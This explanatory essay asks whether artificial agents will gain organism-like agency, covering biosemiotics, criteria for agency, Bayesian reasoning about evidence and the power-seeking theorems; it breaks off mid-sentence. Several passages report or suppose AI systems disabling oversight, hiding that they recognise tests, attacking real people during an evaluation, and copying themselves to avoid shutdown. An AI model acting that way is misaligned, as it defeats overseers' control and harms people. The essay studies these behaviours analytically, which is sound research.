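# Will artificial agents come to resemble living organisms? The forecast and its evidence

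## The forecast and the terms it uses

An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of goals. Bacteria, dogs and people are all agents. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, by Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, describes the autonomous agent of computer science as inspired by the agency that people observe in living systems. One forecast is that artificial agents will acquire four properties of organisms: they will pursue goals, adapt, handle meaning and construct things, including themselves. They may then match human cognition in some domains. Together, the four properties make up organism-like agency. If machines came to have it, the boundary between living and nonliving things would need redrawing, since agency in organisms is, according to *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), "a major distinction between the living and the inert".

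In *Mind, Agency, and Biosemiotics* (2018), the biologist Alexei Sharov forecasts that joining computation to features of agency, such as goal-directedness, adaptability and construction, may produce an artificial system "comparable in some respects to human mind". Sharov works in biosemiotics, the study of signs and meaning in living things. He agrees with the philosopher John Searle that mind is more than computation, and he explores the idea that a mind has to belong to an agent that acts on the world. In his account, human cognition is an advanced form of agency that grew out of simpler forms in animals, plants and single cells.

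The forecast is worded cautiously, with no date and no probability beyond "may". The phrase "in some respects" also makes it a much weaker claim than the better-known forecasts that machines will come to outdo people at practically every mental task. The sentence names only three of the four properties. The fourth, semantic capability, appears just before it, where Sharov treats the capacity to perceive and categorise objects as the mark of a minimal mind. The four-part list is therefore a reconstruction, though one that is fair to his theory.

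Sharov does not say outright that artificial agents "will acquire" lifelike features. He comes closest in an earlier chapter. *Minimal mind* (Sharov, 2013) attributes machines' lack of these features to "our insufficient knowledge and experience". It says that people have only begun to learn how to make mechanisms that program and repair themselves, whereas cells mastered those skills billions of years ago. On that view, engineers could in principle close the gap, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they will.

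### Agents and their goals

Sharov's concept of an agent is deliberately broad. In *Pragmatics and biosemiotics* (Sharov, 2002), he proposed "agent" as a replacement for "interpreter", the usual semiotic term for whatever reads a sign, because "interpreter" sounds human and doesn't imply acting on the world. He described agents as systems that can control their behaviour to increase their values or achieve goals, and he included organisms, evolving lineages, robots and computer programs. In *Semiotic Agency*, Sharov and Tønnessen (2021) describe agents as autonomous systems that incorporate knowledge of how to make sense of their surroundings and use it to achieve their goals. They can include even the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins in a cell, because they assume that a simple agent may interpret signs purely mechanically.

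This definition covers both ribosomes and people, so it gives little indication of how much agency a thing has. Sharov used degrees of autonomy for that, meaning the proportion of a system's behaviours that it has learned and controls. People score high, and robots scored low in 2002. Nothing scores the maximum, because a system must represent a behaviour to control it, and some behaviours resist formalisation. His later slides, *Semiotics of Potential Meanings* (Sharov, 2023), place autonomous human artefacts in a separate class, "dependent agents", alongside organisms, their parts and their groups. This label is consistent with a remark in *Minimal mind* that fully programmed agents can only play supporting roles for agents that evolve and learn. Some biologists deny that a machine can be an agent at all.

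Sharov counts both events, such as catching food or reproducing, and values to maintain, such as an energy balance, as goals. A designer or user sets an external goal, while an agent's own goal arises within the agent. His example of external programming is a self-guided missile, which its makers program to distinguish targets from other objects and follow the target. The missile classifies objects and corrects its course well, but its goal comes entirely from its makers.

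It would be easy to conclude that machines have external goals and animals have their own. Sharov does not draw the line there. Instinct, he points out, is external programming too: an animal's ancestors did it, through the genes. His scheme of 2002 gives three sources for an agent's values:

- Another system can induce them. Parents induce inherited behaviour in their offspring, the larvae of parasitic wasps alter the hormones of their hosts, and engineers induce the behaviour of automata.
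- An agent can learn them, by trial and error or with the help of models.
- An agent can adopt them knowingly, as a person does who joins an organisation and accepts its aims.

Most agents have goals of more than one kind. A machine that pursues an induced goal is nothing new, so the interesting cases would be machines with learned or adopted goals. Adopted goals are hard to classify as either external or the agent's own, because their content comes from outside but the agent chooses them.

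Sharov wrote in 2018 that agents select and execute actions based on "internal goals". A goal can be internal because the system stores it or because it originated in the system. The missile's goal is internal only in the first sense. Much of the disagreement about artificial agents comes from switching between these two senses.

### From triggers to objects

The best-known account of signs comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign relates three things: a vehicle (smoke), an object (fire) and an interpretant (the idea of fire in somebody's mind). This works for people and reasonably well for dogs, but badly inside a cell, where much signalling happens without anything having ideas. Sharov therefore defines signs more broadly, as objects that agents use to encode or control their functions, a definition he carried over from a 2010 article. Sharov and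 Mikhailovsky (2024), in *Pathways to the Origin and Evolution of Meanings in the Universe*, add that a sign acts through its form, not its matter or energy. For example, a dog responds to the particular sound of a whistle, which does not force it to move as a shove would.

Because a sign no longer needs an object, Sharov can distinguish two levels of sign use. At the lower level, which he calls protosemiosis, signs trigger or regulate actions directly, and the agent has know-how without "know-what". Bacteria operate at this level. For example, a triplet of nucleotides in messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, leads the ribosome and a carrier molecule to add an amino acid to a growing protein. A biochemist reads the triplet as standing for that amino acid, but the cell contains no overall representation of the amino acid.

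The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards artificial sweetener, and *The Semiosis of “Side Effects” in Genetic Interventions* interprets this as the bacterium taking the sweetener to stand for its food. On Sharov's scheme, that credits the bacterium with too much. A molecule fits a receptor and the swimming changes, while "food" is a human observer's description. Sharov's more cautious view seems right, if only because it already accounts for the swimming with a simpler description.

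The higher level is eusemiosis, in which signs correspond to objects. Sharov breaks the recognition of an object into three steps. First, signals from many receptors push the agent's internal state to a new starting point. The state then drifts until it settles into one of several attractors, which are stable patterns that the system returns to from many starting points. Each attractor amounts to a category, such as "fruit" or "predator". Finally, the category serves as a checkpoint from which another function, such as eating or running away, can start. Because many combinations of signals end in the same attractor, no single chain of triggers leads from receptor to action. An observer can therefore predict the behaviour better by knowing the categories than by knowing the wiring.

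He defines a minimal mind as a tool for classifying and modelling objects. Modelling means predicting something the agent does not currently perceive. For example, a bird that has once tried to eat a wasp associates wasps with pain and then avoids anything that looks like one. An agent that can classify objects can also have new kinds of goals, such as a class of objects or a particular state of an object. Language comes later. Its signs reproduce the relations between objects, so one agent can pass a whole model to another.

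In Sharov's account, a minimal mind does not require a brain, and he suspects that minimal minds first appeared in single cells with a nucleus. He also holds that robotic devices that process images have artificial minds, though he wrote in 2013 that most artificial minds are static replicas of some part of the human mind.

### The four properties in four systems

The properties are easiest to understand when applied to a bacterium, a dog, a thermostat and a language-model agent. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers usually leave these unchanged after release. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop. A controlling program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a way to run code. If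 the model's text includes a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches some limit. Often the agent can also save notes or files for later sessions to read.

**Goal-directedness** is the tendency to reach a particular end state from many different starting points. A ball rolling to the bottom of a pit does that too, so *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* adds a second condition, that the end state must be far from equilibrium, so that reaching and holding it takes active intervention and a continuing supply of energy. The simplest mechanism is negative feedback, in which the system feeds the effect of a process back to its input to suppress deviations from a reference value. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of the room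 with the set value and switches the heating on or off, and a heated room in winter is not at equilibrium with the air outside. A bacterium steers towards richer surroundings by comparing the current concentration of nutrients with that of a few seconds ago. A dog will go round a fence to get its dinner, even if it has to move away from the food for a while. A language-model agent told to repair a faulty program runs the tests, edits the code in response to the errors and runs the tests again. Like the thermostat, it has a feedback loop and an external goal, but it has a vastly larger range of actions.

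**Adaptability** is the capacity to change behaviour to suit new conditions and to keep what worked. A good test, from Sharov, is whether an agent responds faster when the same situation returns. Water takes the shape of a jug but does not fill it any faster the tenth time. The thermostat also fails, since it switches on its thousandth day exactly as on its first. The dog passes easily. A single bacterium adjusts within narrow limits, but most bacterial adaptation happens in the lineage through mutation and selection, which accumulate information only through the deaths of individuals. The language-model agent is an odd case because it can improve while its weights stay the same. Within a session it can use an error message from ten minutes ago, and saved notes can make a later session faster than the first. Adaptability overlaps with self-enhancement when the agent itself makes the changes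 that improve its later performance.

**Semantic capability** is the ability to classify and model objects and to use signs that stand for them. A thermostat's sensor reading trips a switch without first being classified. The bacterium stays at the level of protosemiosis. The dog can tell its owner from a stranger, and it takes the sight of the lead as a sign that a walk is coming. The language-model agent classifies, describes and predicts objects of nearly every kind using language, which is the top of Sharov's scale. In his account of evolution, minds classified their own bodies first, then external objects, and acquired language last, whereas a language model starts from language. Sharov and Mikhailovsky note in their preface that people can encode meaning in an algorithm or a text and pass it on "in such a frozen state", and that some agents, such as the ribosome, act on signs without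 ever acquiring new meanings. Their definitions don't settle whether a language model holds frozen human meanings or acquires some for itself. They also write in the preface that biosemiotics assumes meanings exist only in living systems, which is in tension with Sharov's willingness to call robots agents.

**Construction** means that an agent makes tools, parts, other agents or copies of itself. The bacterium does this best of the four. It builds practically everything it consists of and then divides in two. The dog grows and heals its own body, has puppies and digs holes, but is a poor toolmaker. The thermostat constructs nothing. The language-model agent writes software, including the instructions for further agents, and could copy its own weights like any other file if it had access to them. It does not make the chips or electricity it runs on.

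The bacterium is far ahead of the language-model agent in construction but far behind it in semantic capability. The comparison therefore gives no overall ranking of the four systems, and the question "How lifelike are artificial agents?" has no single answer.

### Performance and organisation

Many readers will think the thermostat qualifies as goal-directed too easily, usually because nothing is at stake for it. One way to make that objection precise is through autopoiesis, a system's continuous production of its own components and boundary. *Codepoietic Generation of Meaningful Information in the Evolving Biosphere* credits the term to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In a living cell, for example, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes and their raw materials together so that the reactions can continue. These reactions also produce new enzymes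 to replace worn-out ones. If the process stops for long, the cell disintegrates. By contrast, a thermostat stays intact without power, and a language model's weights can sit on a disk for years.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, contrasts two notions of agency. The older one, from the philosophy of action, is based on intention. The newer one comes from the enactivists, who tie cognition to an organism's activity in keeping itself going. It is based on autopoiesis (self-production) and on autonomy in sensing and moving.

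The forecast can be read in two ways. On the functional reading, a system has a property if it reliably behaves as systems with that property do. On the organisational reading, it has the property only if the property arises from what the system does to keep itself in existence. A bacterium pursues food on both readings, because it would starve otherwise. A thermostat pursues warmth only on the functional reading, because it would last just as long in a cold room.

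Sharov partly agrees with both sides. In *Minimal mind* he endorses functionalism, the method of comparing systems by their functions rather than their materials, and says that an artificial system with the functions of an organism would give good reason to call it "alive". But he also argues that programs suit particular bodies and environments, and that functions such as metabolism and growth cannot be transferred to a radically different body. In his view, an agent needs a specific material organisation as well as information.

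The organisational reading also requires more than cell-like chemistry. *Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* discusses synthetic cells, which researchers assemble from molecules in the laboratory. If such a cell's behaviour is not plastic, the cell cannot generate meanings for the signals it receives, and its designer imposes them, "as it happens with machines". This leaves open how to classify a machine with the right kind of plasticity.

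### Five claims

With the two readings in hand, the forecast comes apart into five claims, one for each property and one for human cognition.

| Claim: artificial agents will… | Functional reading | Organisational reading |
|---|---|---|
| pursue goals | They reach end states from varied starting points and in spite of disturbance. | They have goals of their own, which stem from what they need in order to go on existing. |
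| adapt | Their performance improves with experience and the improvement lasts. | They change themselves so as to remain viable when conditions change. |
| handle meaning | They classify, predict and use signs correctly, in unfamiliar cases too. | Signs matter to them because their survival depends on reading them. |
| construct | They make working tools, other agents or copies of themselves. | They continuously produce the parts and the boundary that they consist of. |
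| match human cognition in some domains | They do as well as people at the tasks of those domains. | They do so through cognition that grew out of maintaining themselves, as human cognition did. |

Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, and a machine could satisfy everything in the middle column and nothing in the right-hand one. Two people may therefore agree about every observable fact even if one says that artificial agents "already" pursue goals and the other says they never will.

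The fifth claim needs the most care because its wording is so modest. Read functionally and by itself, it is satisfied even by a pocket calculator, which matches people at arithmetic. Sharov's forecast is substantive because he expects the likeness to a human mind to come from adding the features of agency to computation. A system that equalled people in some domain by computation alone would make the fifth claim true without supporting his theory. Evidence for the theory would have to link the likeness to agency, for instance by showing that a model does better in some domain with goals to pursue, a memory to adapt with and tools to build with than without them.

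## What would count as evidence

An investigator can find out whether a machine is an agent by studying how it works inside or by watching what it does. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls these the architectural and behavioural approaches. Evidence for the organisational reading has to come mostly from the architecture, and evidence for the functional reading from behaviour. The published criteria for agency differ in the same way, so the same machine can count as an agent under some criteria but not others.

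We can compare them using an imaginary case in which a language-model agent looks after a small company's website. The operator has told it to keep the site working. The agent reads error reports, edits the code, runs tests and saves notes for its next session.

### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient. The first is individuality, which means that the system sets the boundary between itself and its surroundings, as a cell does by making its own membrane. A gas in a container does not meet this condition because the container sets its limits. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is an active source of its interactions with its environment. The third is normativity, which means that the system acts according to its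 own norms or goals and can succeed or fail by them, as a bacterium can fail to find food. A planet does not meet this condition because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, but other ordinary cases meet only some of them. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the mother is the one acting. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in that person's body but serve no norm.

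Asymmetry is the hardest to pin down. It can't simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still doing something. Barandiaran and colleagues start from two equations in which the state of the system, S, and the state of the environment, E, each affect the other:

$dS/dt = F_Q(S,E)$ and $dE/dt = G_Q(S,E)$

Q stands for the conditions that govern the interaction, such as having solid ground underfoot. Up to this point, the agent and its environment have equal roles. A third equation, $\Delta p = H_T(S)$, describes what the agent adds, where p is some of the conditions in Q. For a limited time T, the system's own state changes those conditions. A diver's leg muscles change "standing on rock" into "free fall", and gravity then pulls the diver down. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in almost the same way without having acted.

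Their full definition requires a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The system must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Living things can meet these conditions, but being alive is not one of them, as Tomczyk also notes. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that habits or social processes might form such a network, so machines might also qualify.

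*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that current language models do not pass this test. A model fails on individuality because its own activity neither produces nor sustains it. The website agent does slightly better, since its notes change as it works, but that work does not produce or maintain its weights or its server. A model also fails on normativity, because its developers set the measure of error in training and nothing it does puts it at risk of falling apart. It partly meets the asymmetry condition, since a bare model only responds to prompts but an agent can change the files it will read next.

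One of their supporting arguments is now weaker. They say that a model does not recognise its mistakes unless prompted, but an agent that runs tests after every edit catches many of them without prompting. The argument from risk still holds, because the website's failure would not change the agent's weights.

Haidemariam (2026) argues the opposite in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, claiming that AI agents already form, maintain and revise their own goals and that researchers could measure this by indicators such as adaptive recovery. The website agent does form intermediate goals, such as updating a software library before it repairs a page. But these all serve the operator's goal, so they are weak evidence that the agent has goals of its own.

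### A graded list

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) start from behaviour. They follow the psychologist William James in taking intelligence to be the capacity to reach a goal by different means. They count anything that can promote its goals as an agent, including viruses, computer programs and corporations. They list 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, from persistence to morality, but offer no strict definition. The minimum is persistence (working towards a goal despite difficulties) and plasticity (reaching it from different starting points, and being open to a change of goal). A thermostat has both, unlike a lump of granite, which has neither.

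The website agent does well on this list. It is persistent if it keeps working on a fault after several failed repairs. It is plastic because it can start from any of a thousand faults and will take on a new goal if the operator gives it one. It has a diversity of means, since it can restore a backup or rewrite the faulty code. It can also learn through its notes, plan, and use language. The list also includes consciousness and emotional maturity, which are much harder to judge in the agent.

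One machine can do so well on this list and still fail two of the three conditions above because an external goal helps people predict its behavior just as much as a goal of its own would. For Levin and Resnik, attributing a goal is a kind of bet that treating the system as goal-directed will help people predict and control it. The operator makes this bet successfully every day by naming a result and leaving the steps to the agent. Experimenters test the bet by disturbing the system and seeing whether it finds another way, and numerical measures of goal-directedness try to quantify the gain, but this doesn't show whether the goal is the system's own.

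### Functionality, organisation and experience

Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, distinguish three levels at which people attribute agency:

- Agentic functionality is the autonomous coordination of sensing and action in relation to internal variables or goals. The website agent has it.
- Agency-like organisation adds self-maintenance, norms, an individual history and a two-way relation with the surroundings. The agent has a fragment of this, because its notes make it different from a copy that worked elsewhere, but it does not maintain itself.
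- Phenomenal or genuine agency requires adequate evidence of a first-person perspective. Yin and Wu leave this open for artificial systems, and fluent talk about feelings would not settle it for them.

Agency-like organisation is the level that matters most to the organisational reading, and Yin and Wu give a usable test for part of it. They call a condition that matters to a system's own working a "concern". A variable that a programmer has labelled "energy" or "pain" is a concern only if it helps keep the system in operation, constrains what the system does in several domains, leaves the system vulnerable when somebody disturbs the variable, and can change through the system's own history.

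Suppose the website agent has to pay for its computing from an account, and an experimenter drains the account. If the agent carries on as before until it stops, the balance did not concern it. If it instead runs fewer tests, postpones optional work and looks for a cheaper server, all without being told to economise, that is some evidence that the balance does concern it.

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, gives a reason to doubt that training settles everything, which bears on the objection that training put the concern there. In his example, two differently organised tiny neural networks learn the rule "A or B but not both". Both can get all four training examples right and yet agree on only half of all possible inputs, so the examples leave a network's behaviour in new cases partly open. Watson argues that such behaviour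 can belong to the system as a whole, as a product of its own history. If a model pursued a goal in unfamiliar situations, and nobody could trace that goal to anything its developers rewarded, there would be some reason to call the goal the model's own. The reason would be weaker than it is for a bacterium, because the model could drop the goal and lose nothing.

### Observations for and against

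These criteria make it possible to say in advance which observations would bear on each of the five claims.

| Claim: artificial agents will… | Would support the functional reading | Would support the organisational reading | Would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| pursue goals | An agent finds new routes round obstacles and gives up a short-term gain to reach its end. | Without instructions, it regulates something it needs in order to keep running, and adjusts when experimenters change the need. | It drops the goal after a harmless change of wording or a small detour. |
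| adapt | Weeks later, it does better on fresh tasks than an identical copy without its memories. | After damage, it changes itself in ways that restore the conditions it depends on. | The copy without memories does just as well. |
| handle meaning | It agrees on a new sign with a partner, combines it with others and repairs misunderstandings. | Its response to a signal changes when the signal's bearing on its survival changes, though it detects the signal as well as before. | Its success collapses when researchers replace familiar patterns with new ones. |
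| construct | It makes and redesigns tools for jobs its makers did not foresee, or makes copies that can copy themselves. | It keeps replacing its own worn parts, and would stop working if it did not. | Its products work only after people supply the design or mend the faults. |
| match human cognition in some domains | It equals people on unseen tasks under the same conditions. | Its ability grows out of maintaining itself and weakens when experimenters cut that link. | People keep a clear lead on fresh tasks, even where it did well on published ones. |

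The last column mostly concerns the functional reading. In every row, it would damage the organisational reading if the agent behaved the same way whether or not its continued existence depended on what it did. The entry for meaning is close to a physical definition of semantic information, on which information is meaningful to a system only if it helps the system persist. The table sets no thresholds, so "a clear lead" and "a small detour" will need numerical values in any actual experiment.

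### Why behaviour can mislead

Most of the evidence about artificial agents is behavioural, and researchers have misread behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and saw in the videos that the trainers were unwittingly prompting the signs. Researchers had also not ruled out the simpler explanation that the apes signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

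Imitation is the most obvious source of misleading evidence about language models' goals. Developers train the models on text by people, who want things, make plans and deceive one another, and Summerfield and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that models can copy such schemes. Barandiaran and Almendros call the output "purpose-structured", meaning that it has the shape of purposeful behaviour because the training text expressed purposes. A model that writes "I do not want to be shut down" has produced a likely sentence for that point in the story. Imitation matters more to the question of whether an agent has goals of its own than to the functional reading, because an agent that imitates a determined repairer well enough to mend the website has, functionally, pursued the goal.

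Prompts can also supply the goal the experiment is meant to detect. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them that nothing else mattered. The models then learned that their developers wanted something different, and some of them disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that a model can do such a thing (a capability), but it is much weaker evidence that models tend to do it without such prompting (a propensity). A suitable control removes that prompting and keeps everything else the same.

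Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offers little estimate of how much such awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

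Some results from a model that suspects a test still count as evidence. During an evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replicated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such acts as important evidence. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

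### How much one act should count

Suppose the website agent reads a message announcing its shutdown and copies its own files to another server. How far should this raise confidence that it has an own goal of staying in existence? All the numbers that follow are invented. Say that an observer starts with 10% confidence in such a goal (G), that an agent with the goal would make the copy (A) 90% of the time, and that an agent without it would do so 60% of the time, by imitating stories about machines. Bayes' rule gives:

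$P(G|A) = \dfrac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = \dfrac{0.09}{0.63} \approx 0.14$

Seeing the agent copy itself raises confidence that it has the goal from 10% to only 14%, a small increase for such a striking act. Even if an agent with the goal were certain to copy itself, the figure would reach only 16%, because an agent without the goal has a 60% chance of doing the same.

As a control, the same message in a separate run announces the shutdown of a different program, in which the agent has no stake, and the experimenters watch whether the agent rescues that program's files. If imitation would again produce a rescue 60% of the time, but an agent that cares only about its own existence would rescue the files in just 10% of runs, multiplying the chances for the two runs gives the following results.

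| What the experimenters see | Chance if it has the own goal | Chance if it only imitates | Confidence in the own goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It saves itself (no control run) | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| It saves itself but not the other program | 81% | 24% | 27% |
| It saves itself and the other program | 9% | 36% | 3% |

The same self-preserving act can leave the observer nearly three times as confident as at the start, or less than a third as confident, depending on the result of the control.

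The 10% figure for the control is optimistic, though, because an agent with a goal of its own has read the same stories and may imitate them. If it would also rescue the other program 60% of the time, one pair of runs can't raise the probability above the original 14%, and only many runs of both versions would reveal the difference between 90% and 60%. Even that difference could mislead if machines in the training text save themselves more often than they save each other.

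## Arguments that artificial agents will become more like organisms

Theoretical arguments are one way to reach a better starting figure than that invented 10% before anybody runs an experiment. Three of them point towards organism-like agency. They start from how cells work, from what almost any goal requires, and from what customers will pay for. (Another appeals to natural selection among programs that copy themselves.)

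### Continuity with living things

Sharov attributes the gap between machines and organisms to human inexperience. As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Cells work by means of molecular machines, which copy genes, make proteins and assemble more molecular machines.
2. Organisms therefore consist of manufactured parts, and physical mechanisms can in principle do whatever organisms do.
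3. Machines lack some features of organisms because people have only begun to learn how to build them.
4. People will go on learning, and will use what they learn to build machines with those features.
5. So artificial agents will acquire the features.

Sharov holds premises 1 to 3, and premise 4 is an addition. Premise 1 is standard cell biology. Living cells are also proof that self-repairing, self-copying machinery can exist, at least when made of proteins and nucleic acids in water.

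However, another of Sharov's principles seems to count against machines that improve themselves. He holds that agents come from other agents of comparable or higher functional complexity, because each new function takes a long period of evolution or learning by trial and error, and many new functions are therefore unlikely to appear quickly and together. The only exceptions he allows are the simplest self-reproducing molecules at the origin of life, which emerged from non-living components. Human-made devices fit the principle, in his view, because people are functionally more complex than any device they have made.

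"Comparable" must include "slightly greater", because otherwise machines could never build better machines and single cells could never have had human descendants. If each generation of machines can build successors 1% more complex than itself, complexity doubles after 70 generations and grows about a thousandfold after 700. The principle therefore limits how much complexity can increase in one generation, but not the total increase over many. It makes it unlikely that a program will rewrite itself overnight into something with dozens of new functions.

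How fast an agent could enhance itself then depends on how long each trial takes. A program that needs one minute to test a change to itself can try more than 500,000 changes in a year. Testing changes to hardware, or changes whose effects take months to appear, would be far slower. What counts as the parent also matters. A language model comes from a company's engineers, their software and the writing of millions of people, so it could be more complex than any one person without breaking the principle.

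The weakest part of the continuity argument is premise 4, because knowing how to build something is not a reason to build it. Engineers have learned a great deal about flight from birds, but they don't build airliners that reproduce. Drexler (2019) warns in *Reframing Superintelligence* that engineering and biological evolution differ profoundly, and that people who study the future of AI have often made "tacitly biological assumptions". Evolution could keep only lineages that maintained and reproduced themselves, whereas an engineer can sell a machine that does neither, as long as somebody else pays for the electricity and repairs. The continuity argument therefore suggests that organism-like machines are possible, but a forecast also needs some pressure that would bring them about.

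### Instrumental convergence

That pressure might come from the agents' own goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. For example, a woman whose final goal is to see her sister in Rome has the instrumental goal of buying a ticket. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence:

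1. Advanced artificial agents will have final goals, though nobody knows which.
2. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it goes on existing, keeps the same goals, gains resources and improves itself.
3. A capable agent does what makes success more likely.
4. So advanced agents will probably protect themselves and their goals, gather resources and improve themselves, much as organisms do.

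Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Turner and colleagues ask how many of the possible reward functions would make a given action optimal.

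A small example contains most of the idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to outcome A, where it stays for ever. The right branch leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B, C or D and stay there. Only the average reward in the long run counts, so rewards along the way make no difference. Suppose the reward of each outcome is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, which gives:

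$P(\text{the best outcome is on the right}) = \dfrac{3}{4}$

If an agent can either be shut down or reach one of three other outcomes, and the reward for each outcome is drawn at random, avoiding shutdown is the best choice in three cases out of four. With 99 other outcomes, it is the best choice in 99 cases out of 100.

The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be distributed among the outcomes in 24 ways. The largest lands on A in 6 of these and on the right-hand branch in the other 18. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they write that something holds for "most" reward functions.

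The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, R and L, that the agent can reach from its present state. (A long-run outcome is a record of how often the agent visits each state in the limit of infinite time.) It has three conditions:

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process, and the agent maximises average reward.
- R contains a copy of L. That is, swapping some pairs of states and leaving the rest alone turns L into part of R.
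- The outcomes in R and L share no states with any other outcome that could be the unique best for some reward function.

Then $P(R) \geq_{\text{most}} P(L)$, where P is the probability that the set contains an optimal outcome. For any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour R as favour L. If R also contains an outcome outside the copy that could be the unique best, the reverse statement is false. In the example, L is A alone and R is B, C and D. Swapping A with B turns L into part of R, and there are no other outcomes, so all the conditions hold.

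It follows that average-reward agents tend not to end up in any one state where they could stay for ever, if they can reach others like it. Researchers often model shutdown as such a state, with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but varying the scoring. If the player's death leads straight to one "game over" screen while survival leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, most scoring systems favour staying alive, even if they are very different from the real one.

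They also define a state's power as roughly the average, over reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \dfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards, and V\* is the total reward that an optimal policy earns from state s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of s, because the agent is already there and can't influence it. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2 (the average of one draw) and the junction has a power of 3/4 (the average of the best of three draws).

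An action that leads to less power can still be the better choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the second is optimal two times in three. This can happen when a slow road leads to three outcomes and a quick road leads to two of the same three. The slow road keeps more options open, but an agent should take it only if the best outcome is the one the quick road does not reach.

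The theorem is narrower than premise 4. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which is rarely true outside games. And the theorem counts all rearrangements of a reward equally, so a reward for keeping a website working counts the same as one for filling it with irrelevant pictures, although developers are much more likely to choose the former. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

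The theorem's most important limit is that it concerns optimal policies, meaning the best of all possible policies. Deployed agents use whatever policy training happened to produce. Training strengthens actions that earned reward in situations that came up. If an agent never tried to block its shutdown during training, no reward strengthened that behaviour, however much reward it would have earned. Drexler likewise denies that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, must seek those rewards. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to apply to trained policies too. That expectation needs to be tested in experiments on trained models.

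#### Gallow's reply

Gallow gives the most thorough reply in *Instrumental Divergence*, challenging the thesis even for perfectly rational agents. Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, yet few try to become one, because trying takes time and is likely to fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and improve its own mind first.

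Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. Unlike Turner's agents, it may care about anything, including how it reaches an outcome. In a one-off choice between two acts, its desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. If it has to choose between acquiring more computers and not acquiring them, the odds are even. This is consistent with the three in four at the fork, because an agent that turns right there still has a choice to make afterwards. Gallow does find three biases:

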